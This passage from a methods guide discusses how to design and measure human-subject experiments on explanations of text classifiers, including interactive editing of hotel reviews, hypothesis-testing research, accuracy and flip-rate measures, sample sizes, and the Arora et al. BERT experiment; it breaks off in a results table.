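A participant who sees only labels learns almost nothing from the four single-word deletions, since the label stays "fake" each time. A participant who sees probabilities can use the same deletions to rank the words by importance and can see that "bathroom" counts toward "genuine".

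There are still reasons to show only labels. A website that deletes someone's review usually doesn't tell them the probability, so an experiment about such users should withhold it too. Probabilities also let participants flip a label without understanding why it flipped, by changing words at random and keeping only the changes that lower the probability.

Another weakness of probabilities is that they hardly change when a model is confident. Suppose other words in a longer review bring the log-odds to 4.0. Deleting "my" still subtracts 0.9, but the probability falls only from 98.2% to 95.7%, a drop of 2.5 points compared with 20.6 in the first review. At log-odds of 8.0, an interface that rounds to whole percentages would show 100% before and after. A participant who saw all three reviews might conclude that the effect of "my" depends on the context, although its weight is the same in each.

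In a real example, the hotel review with the dusty room, replacing "looked" with "were" lowered the probability by 1.3 points, to 96.8%. This is a larger change than it seems, about 0.53 in log-odds. The same change centered on 50% would have moved the probability by 13 points.

The simplest remedy is to display the log-odds, perhaps as a bar labeled "evidence for fake". In a linear model, deleting "my" would then always shorten the bar by the same amount. In a neural network, the effect could still vary with the context, but the ceiling at 100% would no longer hide it. Participants would need a short introduction to the unfamiliar scale. Another option is to use only reviews with middling probabilities, but the classifier is least sure about those, and people might get a false picture of how it treats the rest.

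Arora and colleagues' interface updated three seconds after the last change, or when the participant pressed a key combination. If it had responded to every keystroke, it would have classified half-typed words. A submit button takes slightly more effort, but it gives researchers a record of only the versions that participants wanted to test.

### When either of two words is enough

Deleting words one at a time can mislead participants even when the feedback is precise. For example, a classifier might assign log-odds of +2 for "fake" to any review that contains "my", "family" or both, and −2 to a review with neither. If a review contains both words, the probability of "fake" is 88.1%, and it stays there when the participant deletes "my", or restores "my" and deletes "family". A careful participant would conclude that neither word matters, yet deleting both lowers the probability to 11.9%.

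LIME would do better here because it deletes words in random combinations. A simplified version that counts all four combinations of the two words equally would give each word a weight of 38 percentage points, and the software would highlight both. The highlights would not show that either word alone is enough, but they would give an editor a reason to delete the pair. Without them, the editor would have to find one pair among the 11,175 in a 150-word review.

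Editors can also find redundant words by deleting a whole sentence and, if the label changes, putting words back one at a time. In this example, restoring either word brings the probability back to 88.1%. Deleting a word tests whether the prediction needs it, and adding it to a text without it tests whether it is enough by itself. The second test is awkward in an interface that allows only deletions from the original text, so the instructions should explain how to do it.

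Repeated words cause the same difficulty. If "family" occurs three times and the classifier checks only whether it is present, deleting one occurrence doesn't change the prediction. An interface can offer to delete every occurrence at once, as LIME does.

### Limits on time and edits

Limits on time or edits make groups easier to compare, and a cap on edits may also discourage random changes. But a tight limit can make people settle for the first idea that seems to work. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) cite experiments in which people tested more widely when they had enough opportunities and no pressure to reach a quick conclusion. A pilot study can show how many edits people make before they start repeating themselves, and the cap should be well above that number.

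Without a limit on editing, participants can differ greatly in how much they edit. In Liu, Lai and Tan's pilot, some participants barely used the editing console and others used it at length, so the researchers added a demonstration video and a reminder to use the console.

Arora and colleagues had participants stop editing a review after three minutes or as soon as the label flipped. Stopping at the flip makes sense for measuring skill at flipping labels, but it limits learning, because someone who succeeds at the first attempt sees only one edited version and never finds out whether a smaller change would have been enough. A session meant for learning should let people continue after the label flips.

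### Valid and invalid edits

Anyone can flip a sentiment classifier by changing "The movie was boring" to "The movie was great". The correct label changes too, so the flip doesn't show any special knowledge of how the classifier works. If researchers score people on flips, they need to require that edits preserve the text's meaning. Arora and colleagues, for instance, did not let participants change the experience of the hotel that a review described.

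Such a rule is harder to justify when people are only learning. Adding "The staff was unfriendly" to a positive review would break the rule, but the classifier's response could still be informative. An experiment could allow any edit during learning and enforce the rule only in the scored test, but participants may then spend their time on text the classifier would never receive in practice.

*iFlip* (2026), a study of automatically generated edits, includes two examples of inserting the word "sports" in its instructions for human raters. Changing "lower profits this quarter" to "lower profits this sports quarter" switches the prediction from business to sports, but inserting "sports" into a sentence about international security leaves the prediction at world news. Someone who made only the first edit might conclude that the word is decisive. The instructions also suggest low ratings for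 unrealistic changes.

Software can screen edits by their word edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. This catches people who delete the review and write their own, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Shortening "My family and I came for a weekend trip" to "We came for a weekend trip" barely changes the meaning, yet it has a distance of four in a nine-word sentence. Changing "I would stay here again" to "I would never stay here again" reverses the meaning with a distance of one.

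People therefore have to check the edits as well, and they should not know which group a participant was in or what the edit did to the output. Otherwise they may judge a successful edit more strictly than a failed one. A language model could make a first pass if people check a sample of its decisions.

Screening edits during the session is better than screening them afterwards. A participant who breaks a rule in the first minute may build every later version on the same forbidden change, and researchers would have to discard them all. Immediate screening lets the participant undo the change, although a false alarm may block a legitimate edit. In either case, researchers should keep rejected edits in the log, because participants can learn from edits that aren't scored.

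### How people choose what to test

With so many possible edits, the value of a session depends on which ones people choose. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule. To discover the rule, the students proposed other sets of three numbers and heard whether each one fit. The rule was that the numbers increase. Most students thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers that increase by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both rules.

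Only six students announced the correct rule at their first attempt. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The successful six had tried an average of 8 sets before their announcement, compared with 3.7 for those who were wrong. Wason also asked for a written reason for each set, and counted how many sets were compatible with the reasons a student had given. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets averaged 1.79 among the successful students and 0.24 among the others. For 18 of the 22 who were wrong, the reason for their first set became at least part of the rule they announced.

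A participant in an editing session could make the same mistake. Suppose the classifier treats any mention of traveling companions as a sign of a fake review, and the participant suspects the word "family". Adding "my family" to genuine reviews will raise the probability of "fake" every time. Only a different kind of edit, such as replacing "family" with "friends", would show that the idea is too narrow. If people edit the way Wason's students chose numbers, the logs will contain few edits before a participant settles on a rule, most of those edits will fit the rule, and the first word edited will often appear in the participant's final description of the classifier.

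Wason built his task so that the obvious tests could never fail. Klayman and Ha argue that people follow a "positive test strategy", mostly examining cases they expect to have the property. Whether this is a mistake depends on how the person's idea relates to the truth. Positive tests cannot expose an idea that is too narrow, like the one about "family", but they are the only tests that can expose an idea that is too broad. For example, if the classifier reacts to "my family" but not to "family" in general, a user who believes it reacts to any use of "family" could discover the error by adding "good for family holidays" to a genuine review, but not by testing reviews without the word.

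Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error when the person doesn't know whether the idea is too narrow or too broad. Let p be the share of texts that the classifier labels fake, and suppose the participant's rule predicts "fake" for the same share. Let a be the probability that a text the rule calls fake proves it wrong, and b the probability that a text the rule calls genuine does so. Their equation then reduces to

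a = b · (1 − p) / p

For a spam filter that flags 5% of messages, a is 19 times b, so positive tests are far better than negative ones. For a classifier that labels half of all reviews fake, the two are equally good.

Rules about single words are usually too narrow, however, which favors negative tests. Suppose "family" appears in 10% of reviews, and the classifier labels 50% of all reviews fake but 80% of those with "family". A review with the word will contradict the rule "fake if and only if it mentions family" 20% of the time, compared with 47% for a review without it. These figures apply to reviews drawn at random, which edited reviews are not. They also apply to a complete rule, and someone who thinks only that "family" raises the probability of "fake" should compare a review with and without the word.

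The wording of the feedback can change how people test rules. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which the experimenter called number sets "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether they fit the rule. People made even fewer negative tests, but they looked for both a DAX rule and a MED rule, tested each with examples they expected to fit, and were much more successful. An interface should therefore label reviews "fake" and "genuine" rather than "flagged" and "not flagged", and the instructions should ask what makes the classifier assign each label.

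How participants are paid may also matter. Experiments cited by Klayman and Ha suggest that people focus more on making each choice succeed when they are rewarded for every success rather than only for finding the rule. A bonus for each flipped review could likewise encourage participants to reuse one reliable edit. Paying for accuracy in the final test would be safer.

### Choosing examples and receiving them

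Wason's students all chose their own tests, so his experiment cannot show whether choosing tests is better than receiving them. In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) had 180 undergraduates learn which of two television channels a loop-shaped antenna would receive. One group set the antenna's size and angle before seeing the channel. A second group saw antennas the researchers had generated, and a third, yoked group saw antennas that members of the first group had designed. For some participants the channel depended on size or angle alone, and for others it depended on both.

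People who designed their own antennas classified new ones more accurately than either of the other groups, for both one-feature and two-feature rules. Accuracy was higher among designers who chose examples closer to the boundary between the channels, where a small change could switch the answer (the correlation between distance and accuracy was −.42 for one-feature rules and −.80 for two-feature rules). Their yoked partners saw the same examples but gained no such benefit. For text editing, this suggests that people may learn much less from a replay of a skilled editor's session than the editor learned from doing it.

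Later experiments agree that choosing helps with one-feature rules but disagree about two-feature rules. In 2014, Markant and Gureckis found that choosing made no difference with two-feature rules. MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the work online. They found a larger advantage for choosing with one-feature rules than the original study had (0.73 standard deviations against 0.47), and in a second experiment choosing also helped with two-feature rules. Even in the 2010 experiment, where choosing helped with two-feature rules, people who chose averaged only about 75% correct on them. Editing should therefore work best for classifiers that respond to individual words, and less well when combinations of words matter.

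The way an interface presents the features also affects which rules people consider. In Markant (2016), in *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, all 112 participants in the first experiment chose their own examples. Some adjusted dials, which look like a size and a separate angle. Others adjusted rectangles, whose height and width people tend to see together as a shape. Average accuracy was:

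| | Rule about one feature | Rule about both features |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 94% | 71% |
| Rectangles | 81% | 88% |

A second experiment came closer to text editing. People typed amounts of a fertilizer and a chemical into two boxes and saw whether a crop succeeded. When the boxes used different units, accuracy was 95% for one-feature rules and 76% for two-feature rules. When both boxes used percentages, accuracy was 86% for both types of rule. By analogy, an interface that deletes one word per click probably encourages people to think about single words, so they may never try deleting the pair that matters. Letting them select and delete phrases would make combinations easier to consider.

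MacDonald and Frank also found that participants who began with a block of ready-made examples improved more, and later chose better examples, than those who began by choosing their own. An experimenter could follow this order by showing participants several reviews with the classifier's outputs before letting them edit. Their study used antennas, so a pilot study should check whether the finding holds for reviews.

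### What to record

The log should hold every version of the text, the time of each edit, the classifier's full output, and any prediction or reason the participant gave. Writing down reasons slows people down, but without them many edits are ambiguous. Someone who deletes "my family" may suspect "my", "family", or the whole phrase. People's statements can also mislead. Wason found that three of his students kept announcing the same rejected rule in new words, apparently believing they had changed their minds. Researchers can catch this only by comparing what participants wrote with what they tested.

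Researchers can use such a log to calculate the share of edits that change only one thing, the number of different words tested, and how often people tried combinations after single deletions had no effect. The log also lets them see how many ideas a participant was considering. Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) describe testing a single idea and weighing all possible ideas as two ends of a continuum. An editor who suspects both "my" and "family" should delete one and keep the other, because deleting both would not show which was responsible, while an editor with only one idea has no reason to separate the two words.

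The measure of distance from the boundary needs more caution. For text, the natural equivalent is how far the log-odds are from zero. Participants whose versions move toward zero may be choosing more informative tests, but if they were told to flip the label, every successful editor will move toward zero, whether by testing ideas or by trial and error. The measure can indicate learning only when participants' goal is to understand the classifier, or when their predictions before each edit are also becoming more accurate.

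## Measuring what participants learned

A log of edits records only what participants tried, so researchers need a test to measure what they learned. They can ask participants to predict the classifier's output, or to edit a text so that the output changes. These tasks require different kinds of knowledge, so an explanation can appear useful on one but not the other.

### Four measures

In the formulas below, f(x) is the category the classifier assigns to text x, and p(c, x) is the probability it gives to category c for that text. The term 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The sums run over the N texts in the test.

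Simulation accuracy on new texts compares the participant's guess gᵢ with the classifier's label for text xᵢ:

(1/N) · Σ 1[gᵢ = f(xᵢ)]

For counterfactual simulation accuracy, the researchers change xᵢ into x′ᵢ and tell the participant the original label. The guess hᵢ concerns the changed text:

(1/N) · Σ 1[hᵢ = f(x′ᵢ)]

Many small edits don't change the classifier's label. If 85% of the edits in a test leave the label unchanged, a participant who always answers "no change" scores 85%. Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing edits that each had a 50% chance of keeping the original output.

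For the other two measures, the participant does the editing. Let x*ᵢ be the participant's version and cᵢ the category the classifier first predicted. Confidence reduction is the average fall in the probability of that category:

(1/N) · Σ [p(cᵢ, xᵢ) − p(cᵢ, x*ᵢ)]

The flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted category changes:

(1/N) · Σ 1[f(x*ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

Researchers have to say whether x*ᵢ is the participant's last version or the best one. The last version can count against the participant by raising the probability, but the best version cannot if the unedited text counts as an attempt.

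The two editing measures can also rank the same edits differently. With two categories, the label flips when the probability of the original label falls below 50%. An edit that lowers this probability from 97% to 51% reduces confidence by 46 points without flipping the label, while one that lowers it from 52% to 49% flips the label with a reduction of only 3 points. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how confident the classifier was about the test reviews before they were edited, so every group should edit the same reviews.

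### Predicting and manipulating

Suppose a linear classifier adds 0.9 to the log-odds of "fake" for each "my" in a review. Each of four test reviews contains "my" once, and a participant knows only that the word counts toward "fake". To lower the classifier's confidence, she changes "my room" to "the room" in reviews labeled fake, and "the room" to "my room" in reviews labeled genuine.

| Total for the other words | Log-odds with one "my" | Label | Confidence before her edit | Confidence after |
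|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +1.4 | Fake | 80.2% | 62.2% |
| −0.4 | +0.5 | Fake | 62.2% | 40.1% |
| −1.4 | −0.5 | Genuine | 62.2% | 40.1% |
| −2.3 | −1.4 | Genuine | 80.2% | 62.2% |

She lowers confidence by 20 points on average and flips two of the four labels. But she can't predict the labels, because she knows only about "my" and all four reviews look the same to her. If she answers "fake" every time, she scores 50%, which is chance. To do better, she would need to know roughly what the other words add up to. Arora and colleagues say they measured edits because people may not grasp the way many factors combine but can still pick up a few associations and use them.

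A participant can also predict well but edit poorly. Suppose a classifier responds to mentions of prices, and reviews that mention prices usually mention the bathroom too. Someone who has noticed that reviews with "bathroom" tend to be classified as genuine will predict well from that correlation, but deleting the word won't change the output. To edit successfully, they need to know which words affect the classifier's output.

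People can predict a classifier's outputs well without being able to describe the rule it follows. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people worked with a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes by whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley. Highlights marked that stretch, more accurately for some groups than for others. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and saw highlights throughout. Of the 51 people with fully accurate highlights, 23 got at least 80% of the predictions without feedback right. When asked what the AI used, 12 of those 23 described the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some of those 11 may have had trouble putting a visual pattern into words.

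*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) separates "knowing that", which people can put into words, from "knowing how" to do or decide something. In those terms, predicting and editing both test knowing how. To find out whether participants could tell a colleague what the classifier relies on, an experimenter has to ask them to write it down and have two people score the answers independently. Baer and colleagues' two coders initially agreed on 173 of the 200 answers.

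### Leakage

Highlights can leak the label even without numbers, for instance if most of a review is highlighted in the color for "fake". The remedy is to withhold explanations during the test, as Arora and colleagues did, and to keep the editing box closed until the participant has made a prediction.

Withholding is impossible when the test is meant to show whether an explanation helps with the very prediction it explains. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for that case. An item counts as leaking if a predictor who sees only the explanation, without the text, gets the model's output right. The gain on an item is the predictor's correctness with text and explanation minus their correctness with the text alone. The adjusted score gives leaking and other items equal weight:

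½ · (average gain on leaking items + average gain on other items)

Suppose 80 of 100 items leak and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 95%, while accuracy on the other 20 falls from 60% to 55%. The raw gain is 27 points, but the adjusted gain is only 15. However, the correction is unreliable when almost every item leaks. Hase and colleagues, using a language model as the predictor, estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. At 97%, a 30-item test would contain about one item that didn't leak, and half of the adjusted score would depend on that item.

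### Guessing the true label

People can also score well by judging the text itself. If a participant recognizes the true label with probability h, the classifier is right with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability

h · m + (1 − h)(1 − m)

Someone who judges the sentiment of film reviews with 95% accuracy would match a 90% accurate sentiment classifier 86% of the time while knowing nothing about it. People tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, but someone with that accuracy would still match a 90% accurate classifier 58% of the time. In Arora and colleagues' experiment, people without explanations matched the neural classifier 57% of the time. A score somewhat above 50% is therefore not evidence that participants learned anything about the classifier.

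Hase and Bansal solved this problem by balancing right and wrong predictions, which sets m to 50%, so the formula gives 50% for any value of h. They used equal numbers of all four combinations of true label and predicted label. They also checked that participants understood this, since people who expect an accurate classifier will keep labelling the texts by their own judgment.

A balanced test contains a much higher share of classifier mistakes than people would meet in practice. Someone who predicts 90% of the classifier's correct labels and 40% of its mistakes scores 65% on a balanced test, but in everyday use would correctly predict 85% of the labels from a classifier that is 90% accurate. Reporting accuracy separately for correct labels and mistakes lets readers calculate either figure.

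Balancing does not remove every shortcut. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* gave language models balanced tests with only a task description and the category names, and the models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. Always answering with the true label would have matched it only 50% of the time, so the models must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes themselves. People might likewise make the same mistake as the classifier on a sarcastic review.

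Researchers can replace the category names with "Class 0" and "Class 1", but explanations may then reveal which name belongs to which class. In the same paper, a dummy explanation that revealed only this scored higher than every real method. Highlighting "dentistry" in a biography labeled "Class 0" could likewise help people decode the labels without teaching them anything about how the classifier works.

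### Prior intuition

Even in a balanced test, some participants may guess correctly what a classifier responds to before they see it work. A pre-test measures this by collecting predictions before the session starts. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested people's intuition before showing them any of the model's predictions. Hase and Bansal's first round of forward predictions came after the unexplained examples, so it measured intuition and early learning together.

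Random assignment already makes groups similar in intuition on average. A pre-test lets researchers check whether anyone improved, and it can make comparisons between groups more precise. Subtracting the pre-test score from the post-test score is risky because both contain chance errors. If the scores are equally variable, subtraction reduces noise only when they correlate above .5, and scores on short tests may not. Using the pre-test score as a predictor in a regression avoids this problem.

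Experimenters can instead choose material about which people have no intuitions. Baer and colleagues generated random curves with peaks and valleys about as large as the ones that determined the class, so nobody could find the relevant stretch by eye. Text gives people more to go on, but hotel reviews are a better choice than film reviews because people have weaker intuitions about them.

### Forgetting

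Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from 16 examples when they made predictions later, so a low score may reflect poor memory rather than a poor explanation. Arora and colleagues interleaved training and testing, with one test review after every two training reviews.

Interleaving can understate what participants learned, because they answer some test items when they have barely started. If accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 60% over a session, the average is 55%, which reflects only half of the final gain. Researchers can plot accuracy by item position or add a few test items at the end. In Baer and colleagues' training phase, the group with fully accurate highlights was reliably above chance by the seventh prediction, but no other group reached that point within 20 predictions.

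Whether forgetting is a flaw in the test depends on how people will use the explanation. A moderator who will have the explanation on screen every day doesn't need to remember it, but someone who reads a single report about a classifier does.

### Finding a good edit by trial

Arora and colleagues kept the live feedback during the test, so participants could still lower the probability by trial and error. Suppose random rewordings change the probability by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A participant who keeps every change that helps and undoes the rest would lower the probability by about 2 points per attempt on average. Over eight attempts, about as many as people made per review in that experiment, the probability would fall by about 16 points.

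Every group can use this strategy, so a difference between groups may still reflect what they learned. But trial and error raises everyone's score, and people without explanations may rely on it more, which would hide part of the explanations' benefit. The feedback on each test review also gives participants further training.

The remedy is to have participants submit one edited version, with a limit on the number of changed words, and to score it without showing them the result. Random rewording then gives no advantage on average. Researchers who have already run an experiment with live feedback can get something similar from their logs by scoring only each participant's first edit of each test review, made before they saw any feedback on it. These first edits may understate what people knew, since some will have been quick experiments rather than best attempts.

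Feedback does belong in the test if the researchers want to know how easily people could manipulate a public system. The result then measures people's skill with the system in front of them as well as what they learned in training.

### Interactive reconstruction

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, based a test on adjusting a model with live feedback. Their models generate an image or a curve from a short list of numbers, called a representation. Each number controls one property, such as size or horizontal position, in an interpretable model, but changes several properties at once in an entangled model.

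Participants saw a starting image and a target image, and moved a slider for each number in a representation z until the two images matched. The model g turns z into an image g(z), which matches the target when the distance between them is below a fixed threshold. In the tests with simple shapes and curves, a match required 90% agreement, and the screen displayed the agreement throughout. Participants could skip an item after 30 seconds of active effort.

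The comparison task resembled simulation. Participants saw an image and guessed whether one of its numbers was low, medium or high, with the help of sample images for each level. Fifteen people did each version of each task, and everyone worked with both an interpretable and an entangled model:

| | Interpretable model | Entangled model |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes: matched the target | 75% | 15% |
| Curves: matched the target | 83% | 34% |
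| Shapes: guessed the level | 75% | 61% |
| Curves: guessed the level | 65% | 81% |

Participants did clearly better with the interpretable model on the reconstruction task both times. On the guessing task with the curves, they did better with the entangled model, partly because its samples were so alike that people could match them by eye. In interviews, participants said they had made these guesses without trying to understand the model.

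Some people did use trial and error during reconstruction. When they couldn't work out what the sliders did, they moved one after another, watching the agreement score until it stopped rising. One person found this easy enough to hold a conversation while doing it. The method was slow, though, and Ross and colleagues recorded the whole path as well as the outcome. One of their measures adds up the error over the time a person spends on an item. With the interpretable model, this total was less than half as large for the shapes and less than a third as large for the curves.

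An experiment on text could borrow that idea by averaging the probability of the original category over all the versions a participant tries. Someone who knows which words matter will lower that probability at once, while someone who is guessing will make many edits that barely change it. The analogy is limited because five sliders allow a systematic search that a 150-word review does not, and because Ross and colleagues compared different models, not different explanations of the same model.

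### How many participants

In quantitative studies, researchers commonly regard a power analysis as the gold standard for justifying a sample size, according to *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023). It estimates how many people an experiment needs in order to detect an effect of a given size. For simulation accuracy, the calculation can start from the chance error in a person's score. With a 57% probability of getting each of 30 items right, the variance of the score is

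0.57 × 0.43 / 30 ≈ 0.0082

The standard deviation is the square root, about 9 points. With 25 people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(2 × 0.0082 / 25) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. Such an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.2 points, but would usually miss a 3-point gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 points with the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

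2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0082 / 0.03² ≈ 143 people

These figures are minimums, because they assume that everyone has the same 57% chance of answering correctly. In reality some people learn more than others. If their underlying accuracies have a standard deviation of τ, the variance of a score on k items becomes

p(1 − p)/k + τ² · (1 − 1/k)

Baer and colleagues' data show how large τ can be. Chance alone would have given their 20-item scores a standard deviation of 10 to 11 points, but the actual figures ranged from 12.5 to 23.7 points across the four groups. This implies a τ of about 6 points in the group that learned least and 22 in the group that learned most. For the 30-item test, such differences would have the following effects:

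| τ (points) | Standard error with 25 people per group (points) | People per group to detect a 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 143 |
| 6 | 3.1 | 203 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 311 |
| 22 | 6.6 | 959 |

A longer test reduces only the chance error. Doubling it to 60 items would halve the number of people needed if everyone were alike, but with a τ of 10 points the number would fall only from 311 to 243. In that case, recruiting more people is a better use of money than asking each person more questions.

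The spread of individual scores can itself be a finding. With fully accurate highlights, Baer and colleagues' participants clustered either near chance or at high accuracy. A plot of individual scores shows whether a 3-point average gain came from everyone learning a little, or from one person in ten gaining 30 points and the rest gaining nothing.

If an experiment finds no significant difference, a further test is needed to conclude that an explanation doesn't help. Baer and colleagues decided in advance that a 10-point loss in accuracy would matter, and checked whether their data ruled it out. When the highlights' overlap with the relevant stretch fell from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and they could rule out a loss of 10. When the overlap fell from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. This drop wasn't significant, but they couldn't rule out a loss of 10.

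### Self-rated understanding

Researchers still ask people how well they understand a classifier, which is much easier than testing them. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points. These ratings don't show whether people could have predicted or changed an output.

Ratings mostly don't rise and fall with test scores, so they aren't a reasonable substitute for them. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of the people shown the least accurate highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their group averaged 52.5% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Across the groups, none of the five ratings correlated with test accuracy above .24. The correlations were somewhat higher, from .28 to .43, among people shown fully accurate highlights, so ratings were least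 informative where the explanations were bad. Hase and Bansal estimated that when the rating of an explanation of a text rose from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale, the change in correct predictions could be anywhere from a fall of 2.9 percentage points to a rise of 5.2.

People can also give higher ratings to the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated AI, which explained its advice by either listing the ingredients it had recognized or showing similar meals. Most people (63%) preferred the lists. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. Their ratings of how well they understood the AI did not differ between the two.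 A simulation test with other participants did not reveal the difference either, since accuracy was 64% with both explanations. Researchers who care about people's decisions therefore have to measure those decisions directly.

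## The hotel-review experiment in full

People given a list of 40 influential words lowered a neural classifier's confidence more than twice as far as people without the list, but the list did not help them predict the classifier's output. Arora and colleagues reported this at the AAAI conference in 2022. All participants could edit hotel reviews and see how the output changed. For each classifier, the groups differed only in the explanation they saw while learning.

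### The reviews and the classifiers

The experiment used a public collection of 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake. Arora and colleagues say people can tell them apart with about 60% accuracy, while *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes human accuracy as no better than chance. Classifiers get about 90% right by using signals that people overlook or would find counterintuitive. Fake reviews, for instance, tend to be vaguer about where things are and use less concrete language. This accuracy may not carry over to other reviews, since dishonest writers can learn to avoid such signals.

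Arora and colleagues trained two classifiers. The first, a logistic regression on single words, was 87.8% accurate. Its inputs were TF-IDF scores, which are higher for words that occur often in a review and rarely in the rest of the collection. The second was BERT, a neural network from Google that processes each word in the context of the words around it. It was 89.8% accurate after training on the hotel reviews.

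Highlights based on the logistic regression's coefficients describe that classifier exactly, whereas every explanation of BERT in the experiment was approximate.

### Seven groups

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of seven groups:

| Classifier | Explanation during training |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None |
| Logistic regression | Highlights from the classifier's own coefficients |
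| BERT | None |
| BERT | LIME highlights |
| BERT | Integrated-gradients highlights |
| BERT | Highlights from a student model's coefficients |
| BERT | The same student highlights, plus a list of 40 cue words |

Each group had 25 people, except for one that lost two members for breaking the rules, so there were 173 participants in all.

### The student model and its cue words

The student was a linear model trained to reproduce BERT's predictions. The original 1,600 reviews were too few to train it on, so Arora and colleagues downloaded about 13,700 more from the travel site TripAdvisor. They ran BERT on these reviews and trained the student on its predictions. They didn't need to know which of the new reviews were fake, because the student was supposed to copy BERT's mistakes too.

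The student agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews, but this figure is hard to interpret. Most reviews on TripAdvisor are presumably genuine. If BERT labeled 80% of them genuine, a student that always answered "genuine" would agree with it 80% of the time. The researchers don't report how many reviews BERT labeled fake or whether they measured agreement on reviews the student had not seen in training.

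They used the student's coefficients to choose which words to highlight in each review. Beside the training reviews, they also showed participants a list of global cue words, made up of the 20 words with the largest weights for "fake" and the 20 with the largest weights for "genuine".

Highlights from a student model are more consistent than LIME's. The student has a single coefficient for "family", so the word counts toward the same class in every review. LIME fits a new linear model to each review and can highlight "family" in one but not in the next. If the student copies BERT well, its highlights would make it easier to learn how BERT generally treats the word.

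### A 90-minute session

Arora and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk who had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 500 completed tasks. Candidates first worked on two reviews without explanations. The researchers turned away anyone who guessed the label within five seconds, skipped the editing, wrote ungrammatical text or changed what the review said about the stay. Those who passed could earn $20 for the main session, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flipped label.

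The session had 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. On each training review, participants guessed the label and then saw the classifier's label, its confidence and, in most groups, an explanation. Next they edited the review to lower that confidence. The output and the highlights changed as they worked, and editing ended when the label flipped or three minutes had passed. Participants followed the same steps on test reviews, but without explanations.

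Participants could paraphrase the review and change details unrelated to the hotel. The researchers discarded edits with a word edit distance above 90% of the review's length and edits that deleted half of the original words. These limits would catch only very heavy rewriting, so the researchers also read the remaining edits.

Everyone trained on the same 20 reviews. For the test, the researchers divided participants into five cohorts and gave each cohort a different set of ten reviews, so the test results depend less on a few unusual reviews than the training results do.

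### What people could do after the explanations disappeared

The results for BERT were:

| Explanation during training | Simulation accuracy | Flip rate in test | Confidence reduction in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Student coefficients | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Student coefficients and cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

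People who had seen the cue words flipped about three of their ten test reviews, compared with about one in ten for people who had seen no explanation. This is a large improvement, but they still failed on two thirds of the reviews.

Flipped reviews can account for much of the average 23.6-point reduction in BERT's confidence, so the typical reduction may have been smaller. Suppose every test review started at 97%, like the review with the dusty room. Each flip would then lower the confidence by at least 47 points, so flips on 31.6% of the reviews would contribute at least about 15 of the 23.6 points. Confidence on the remaining reviews would have fallen by less than 13 points on average. The flip rate and the average reduction therefore largely measure the same success, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

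Simulation accuracy was close to chance in every group. People without explanations scored 57.1%, about what they would score by judging the reviews themselves, so there is no sign that editing taught them to predict BERT. But the score averages all 30 guesses, which could hide some improvement toward the end.

Arora and colleagues call this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could test the classifier on inputs they chose and still gained nothing from explanations. The result makes it less plausible that explanations failed in earlier studies because people had no chance to check what the highlights suggested. But participants had only three minutes per review, and the bonus for flips gave them a reason to look for edits that worked instead of studying the classifier as a whole.

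### How certain the differences are

To estimate the effect of each explanation, Arora and colleagues used a regression of the form

y = β₀ + β · x + α

Here y is the outcome, such as the confidence reduction, and β₀ is its level without an explanation. The variable x is 1 for people who had the explanation and 0 for people who did not, so β is the explanation's effect. The term α allows for cohorts with easier or harder test reviews. Because of this adjustment, the estimates differ slightly from the differences between the averages above. For BERT they were, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

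| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Flip rate in test | Confidence reduction in test |
|---|---|---|---|
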